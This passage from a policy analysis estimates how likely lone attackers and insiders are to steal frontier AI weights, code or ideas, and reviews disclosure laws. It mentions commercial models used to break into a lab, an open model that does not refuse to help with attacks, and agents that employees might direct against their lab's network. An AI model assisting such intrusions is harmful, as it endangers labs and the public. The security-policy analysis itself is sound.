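A lab that runs the model can also see what its customers ask and close their accounts, so anyone who used OpenAI's model to attack OpenAI would be revealing the plan to the company. An attacker can avoid this by choosing another company's model, as the Hacktron researchers did when they used Claude to get into OpenAI's code. Their intrusion is the closest real example of a small group using a commercial model against a frontier lab, though it is unclear how much Claude contributed.

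### Open models a few months behind

These restrictions matter less if an attacker can download a model that is almost as good. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

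AISI based the estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because AISI has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks a hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

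Open models were also cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. RAND's lone professional could pay for more than 200 runs with GLM-5.2, but the extra runs are of little use if the model gets stuck at the same point each time.

Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 and did not refuse to help with attacks, according to The Decoder. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint UK-US evaluation, still placed it well below the newest closed models.

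If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the NCSC also expects open models of about that ability during 2027. However, AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

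The delay gives labs a little time to prepare. Anthropic's last big effort kept most teams busy from early April to early summer, and another that long would use up most of a four-month lead.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. A frontier lab has each new model before its customers do and can use it without safeguards to look for weaknesses in the lab's own systems. The lab also has far more computing power than any lone attacker, as well as the source code and network plans that an outsider would have to discover.

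There is some evidence that AI helps defenders find vulnerabilities. AISI tried several models on its own research platform, and all of them found flaws worth fixing. A senior NCSC official, Chichester, said the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use AI to find flaws in their products, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

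After finding a flaw, a lab still has to fix it without breaking anything else. An attacker needs only one flaw that the lab has missed or hasn't yet fixed. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, but RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL2 allows three weeks for updates to production systems. In three weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete more than 30 runs of median length on Zero Energy, one after another. A lab that only just meets the benchmark therefore patches more slowly than it should to defend against a lone attacker with a strong model.

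Attackers seem to be using AI more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the rise may be because victims now look for signs of AI, and the figure doesn't separate individuals from groups or states.

Even so, a thousand people who use the same open model to search the same lab's systems for flaws will tend to find the same ones, and the lab can use that model to look for them too.

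### Which steps become cheaper

AI most clearly helps an attacker with the technical work of finding flaws, turning them into working attacks, and getting from a first foothold to more valuable systems. One skilled person with an unrestricted model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could probably match a small team at this work. The models that a lone attacker can freely use at the end of 2026 help less, and how much they help is harder to judge.

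AI tools do much less to close the other gaps between a lone professional and a team of ten. An AI agent can't carry a recorder into a meeting room, pay a large bribe, or send a file faster than the network allows. It also can't make a second employee approve a request, although it may find a flaw in the system that enforces the approval. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

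The steps that AI doesn't help with limit how much it can raise an outsider's chance of completing the theft. If the theft takes five independent steps and the outsider has a 50% chance at each, the overall chance is 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at three of those steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to 18%. Even if AI made those three steps certain, the overall chance would be only 25%, because the other two would still be at 50%.

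AI also helps someone stealing code more than someone stealing weights. Suppose it cuts a break-in from three weeks to 15 hours, and the lab caps outgoing data at one megabit a second. Stealing five gigabytes of code then takes about 26 hours in total, down from three weeks. Stealing a terabyte of weights still takes more than 93 days, down from 114, because the transfer takes nearly all the time. The lab therefore loses most of its chance to catch the code thief but little of its chance to catch the weight thief.

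Among insiders, AI may most help employees who have no access to the weights and no hacking skills. Their position is quite close to the accidental starting position in Zero Energy, inside the network but without the right login. A lawyer or designer who could never have broken into a research system alone might now get an agent to try, though from a work computer that the lab can monitor. An AI assistant can also help an employee find out where to look, and the accused OpenAI engineer allegedly used one this way. An engineer who can already copy the weights gains almost nothing from AI because they don't need to break in.

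## How much the public record leaves out

The public learns of a theft only if someone discovers it and tells people outside the company. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but a lab could have missed one or kept it quiet. People who think the known cases understate the danger cite both possibilities, along with secret government investigations and intelligence.

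### Thefts that nobody notices

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab has to notice the copying. Google apparently took more than 18 months to find Linwei Ding's uploads. If an employee memorises a training method instead of copying it, the lab's logs won't show the theft.

RAND warns that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said the "vast majority" of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who judges feasibility only from detected operations will underestimate advanced attackers.

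The experts were describing attacks that someone had already detected, so their statement is better evidence that attacks are kept quiet than that they go undetected. It is also hard to check, because RAND interviewed only six government specialists in information security and doesn't report how many attacks they had in mind or how many of the targets were AI companies.

The finding applies only partly to lone attackers. A state can build tools that no defender has seen before and wait years for a result, whereas a lone professional has a few weeks and relies mostly on public tools, which security software is more likely to recognise. Some lone thieves also reveal the theft. Anyone who publishes a model, demands a ransom or offers code for sale alerts at least the lab, as TeamPCP did when it advertised Mistral's repositories.

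Lone thefts of weights are probably easier to notice than state thefts. But a lone theft of an idea may be the hardest of all to detect, because an engineer who wants to use an old employer's methods in a new job has a strong reason to hide the theft.

### Thefts that companies keep quiet

The public learned of the 2023 breach of OpenAI's staff forum 15 months after the company's staff did, and only because two people talked to The New York Times. According to the newspaper, executives told staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual.

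In that case, the lab stayed silent partly because it believed the attacker was acting alone. A lab that suspects a foreign government has an obvious reason to call the authorities, but one that suspects a single hacker or unhappy employee may treat the breach as a private matter that it can resolve by closing an account or dismissing someone.

Companies have other reasons to say little. News of a theft may worry customers and investors and encourage imitators. A trade secret lawsuit requires the company to describe what it lost, and the other side's lawyers will ask how well it protected the material. A confidential settlement in which the employee returns the files avoids all of this. The public heard about Xuechen Li because xAI chose to sue him, and nobody outside the labs knows how many similar disputes ended privately.

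Labs and prosecutors sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from the public. RAND accepts that labs hold information about their security that they can't responsibly share. Prosecutors may keep charges sealed until an arrest so that the suspect doesn't flee or destroy evidence.

Governments also withhold evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) November report on Chinese AI models has a classified annex. In the public part, the committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which is different from stealing their weights. Readers without a clearance can't tell whether the annex mentions thefts from labs, and its existence is not evidence that it does.

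The public hears of a theft only if the lab notices it and someone then discloses it. If labs notice two-thirds of thefts and half of those are disclosed, the public hears of one theft in three. Both fractions are probably smaller for state operations.

### What zero known cases can show

A clean record still puts a rough upper limit on the risk. Five labs observed for four years make 20 lab-years. If each lab has the same chance *p* of losing its weights in any one year, the chance of no theft in 20 lab-years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is the 95% upper limit on each lab's yearly risk, because if the risk were any higher, at least one theft would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

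This calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only one in three does, 14% a year is the upper limit for public thefts only, and the upper limit for all thefts is three times as high, about 42% a year.

The table gives the chance that the public would know of no theft after 20 lab-years, for different levels of risk and openness.

| Yearly chance of theft at each lab | Every theft becomes public | One in three does | One in ten does |
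|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 71% | 90% |
| 14% | 5% | 38% | 75% |
| 42% | Under 0.01% | 5% | 42% |

The actual risk could be well below the upper limit. A yearly risk of 1% for each lab fits the clean record much better than one of 14%, but the record can't prove that the risk is that low. At 14%, the chance that at least one of the five labs loses its weights in a given year is 53%, compared with 5% at 1%. If fewer than about 14% of thefts become public, a clean record sets no upper limit.

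Even the count of 20 lab-years overstates the evidence. Meta released the weights of its main models publicly for most of the period, so nobody needed to steal them. Excluding Meta leaves 16 lab-years and raises the limit from 14% to 17%, assuming every theft becomes public. If news of a theft typically takes two years to emerge, only the first two of the four years provide much evidence, and the limit for all five labs is 26%.

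The calculation also treats every lab-year as alike and independent, but a flaw in software that several labs use could expose them all in the same month. Models have become so much more valuable since 2023, and attackers' tools so much better, that an early year with no known theft is weak evidence about 2027. Labs have also strengthened their defences, which lowers the risk.

These limits apply to thefts by anyone, including states. Lone attackers account for only some of the thefts, and theirs are probably more likely to become public, so the clean record is better evidence about them than about intelligence services. There is no clean record for code and research ideas, since some cases are already known.

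### Claims that the labs are already penetrated

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that he assumed American AI labs were fully penetrated and that China was downloading their research and code every night. He argued that the labs had none of the vetting and guarded buildings of a secret weapons project, which suggests that a theft would have been possible but not that one took place.

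After the FBI arrested Alfozan, Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, said in the Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." The article gives no data behind that ratio, and Watt was talking about spies in companies, not copied models. If the ratio did hold for thefts of weights, the public would see one case in seven, and the upper limit from 20 lab-years would be 97%, which is too high to be useful.

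In the same article, Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Google Cloud, makes the more cautious claim that having so much value concentrated in a few AI companies makes them bigger targets. He invests in a company that sells insider-risk software, but his claim doesn't depend on secret knowledge.

In April 2025 Time reported a more specific claim from a former OpenAI researcher, who had told Gladstone AI, a consultancy that studies AI security, that OpenAI had left weaknesses unfixed for months after staff reported them. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. A first-hand account is better evidence than an outsider's assumption, but this one concerns what a thief could have done, and the public can't check the details.

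In July 2026, a group of companies argued for open-weight models by citing the possibility of hidden breaches. Their open letter had 25 signatories, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The signatories wrote that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). The general warning is true, but the quoted passage names no breach. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the chips that run open models.

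If Chinese companies already had routine access to the weights, they would hardly need the large distillation campaigns that Anthropic accuses them of running. This argument is stronger against the claim of nightly downloads than against a single hidden theft, because a government might hold stolen weights without sharing them with its companies. It also doesn't rule out a lone thief who keeps a model for private use.

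The claims are easier to believe for code and internal discussions, since outsiders have reached both at OpenAI.

### What the reporting laws cover

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the American state laws would not cover most thefts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to weights or exfiltration of them counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

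An engineer could therefore copy a lab's best model and sell it, and this clause would not require the lab to report anything until someone was hurt. If the buyer used the model in an attack, the lab might never learn that its model was involved.

The rest of the definition doesn't fill the gap. It includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the lab's share price does not count as damage. The definition doesn't mention source code or research methods.

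California also exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office will produce only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. A summary that listed no thefts would mean only that no lab had reported a theft that injured someone, not that no theft had taken place.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. The state will produce its first anonymised summary in 2028. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, stolen weights also count as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

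New York's legislature first passed a wider rule in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says it covered theft, accidental release and unauthorised access to weights if the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A lab would probably have had to report the theft of a dangerous model even if nobody had used it yet. An amendment in March 2026 removed this wider duty and brought several definitions into line with California's. The state's new AI office can still add reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it happens.

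The European Union's rules come closer to covering theft itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

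Investors may learn more than citizens. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so the rule now matters more for AI. The theft of its best model would very probably be material, but the copying of a few research documents might not be, and the company makes that judgement itself. The Attorney General can also delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

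### Employees and auditors as sources

Staff could reveal a theft that a lab chose not to disclose. California's law forbids labs to punish some employees for telling the state's Attorney General about certain dangers or breaches of the law. The protection applies to those who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which here also include weight thefts that damage property, so it may cover more of the security staff.

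An employee still needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and keeping an ordinary theft secret may do neither.

A second duty, which might matter more, requires large developers in California to publish how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must then follow what they published and not make materially false statements about it. If investigators of a theft found that the promised controls had never existed, the lab could face a penalty even if nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's valuation.

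The California law doesn't require an independent security audit, and Wiley's summary of the New York law doesn't mention such a requirement. Large developers only have to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven systems of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strictest proposal for AI combines incident reports with audits, on-site inspections, government break-in tests and whistleblower protection, and would publish the names of companies that break the rules.

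Inspectors and testers can read a lab's access logs and check whether it would have noticed an intruder, without waiting for it to admit a theft. Mitch and colleagues expect this system to give the best security of the four approaches they compare, at the highest cost to the industry. They expect the least from voluntary cooperation, because companies would adopt it unevenly.

California may go further. In November 2026 it proposed measures including independent monitors for AI labs, according to Hashim and colleagues. Monitors could help count thefts if the final rules gave them access to security incidents as well as safety tests.

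### Representative Khanna's letters

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of their companies' defences (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

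Khanna wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead, so his request covers lone hackers as well as governments. It is less clear whether a company would count an employee who copied files for a new job as a "hostile actor". The request is also limited to weights, so it doesn't cover thefts of code or research ideas.

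The number of attempts would be particularly useful for judging a lab's overall risk, but labs would have to agree on what an attempt is for their counts to be comparable. One company might count every deceptive email sent to an engineer, while another might count only intruders who reached a server with weights on it.

The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no answer from any of them appears to have become public since. A letter from one representative doesn't oblige them to reply. They could also answer Khanna privately, which would add nothing to the public record.

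### Openness and the help it gives attackers

California's lawmakers justified keeping incident reports secret by warning that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while an intruder is still in the system or the vulnerability is still open, but a weaker reason to withhold it permanently. Hacktron's researchers published an account of their intrusion after OpenAI had fixed the flaws, and the public learned that three people could reach a frontier lab's code.

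Outsiders judging the risk need mostly different facts from those an attacker needs. A lab could state what kind of material it lost, whether the thief was an employee, how much data left the network and how long it took to discover the theft, without showing anyone else how to get in. The exact route, the limits on outgoing data and the alarms that failed would be much more useful to an attacker, so the lab could share those details in confidence with auditors and other labs.

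Some risk remains even with this division. News that one employee succeeded may encourage others to try. There are also so few frontier labs that an anonymised report of a theft would lead people to try to identify the victim. A lab that disclosed a theft voluntarily would look less secure than competitors that had kept theirs quiet, so few labs will want to go first. Requiring all labs to disclose thefts would remove that disadvantage.

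Such a duty would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it. If labs noticed two-thirds of thefts and had to disclose every one they noticed, 20 lab-years without a report would put the upper limit at about 21% a year, half the 42% that applies when only one theft in three becomes public. The limit would fall to 14% only if labs also noticed every theft.
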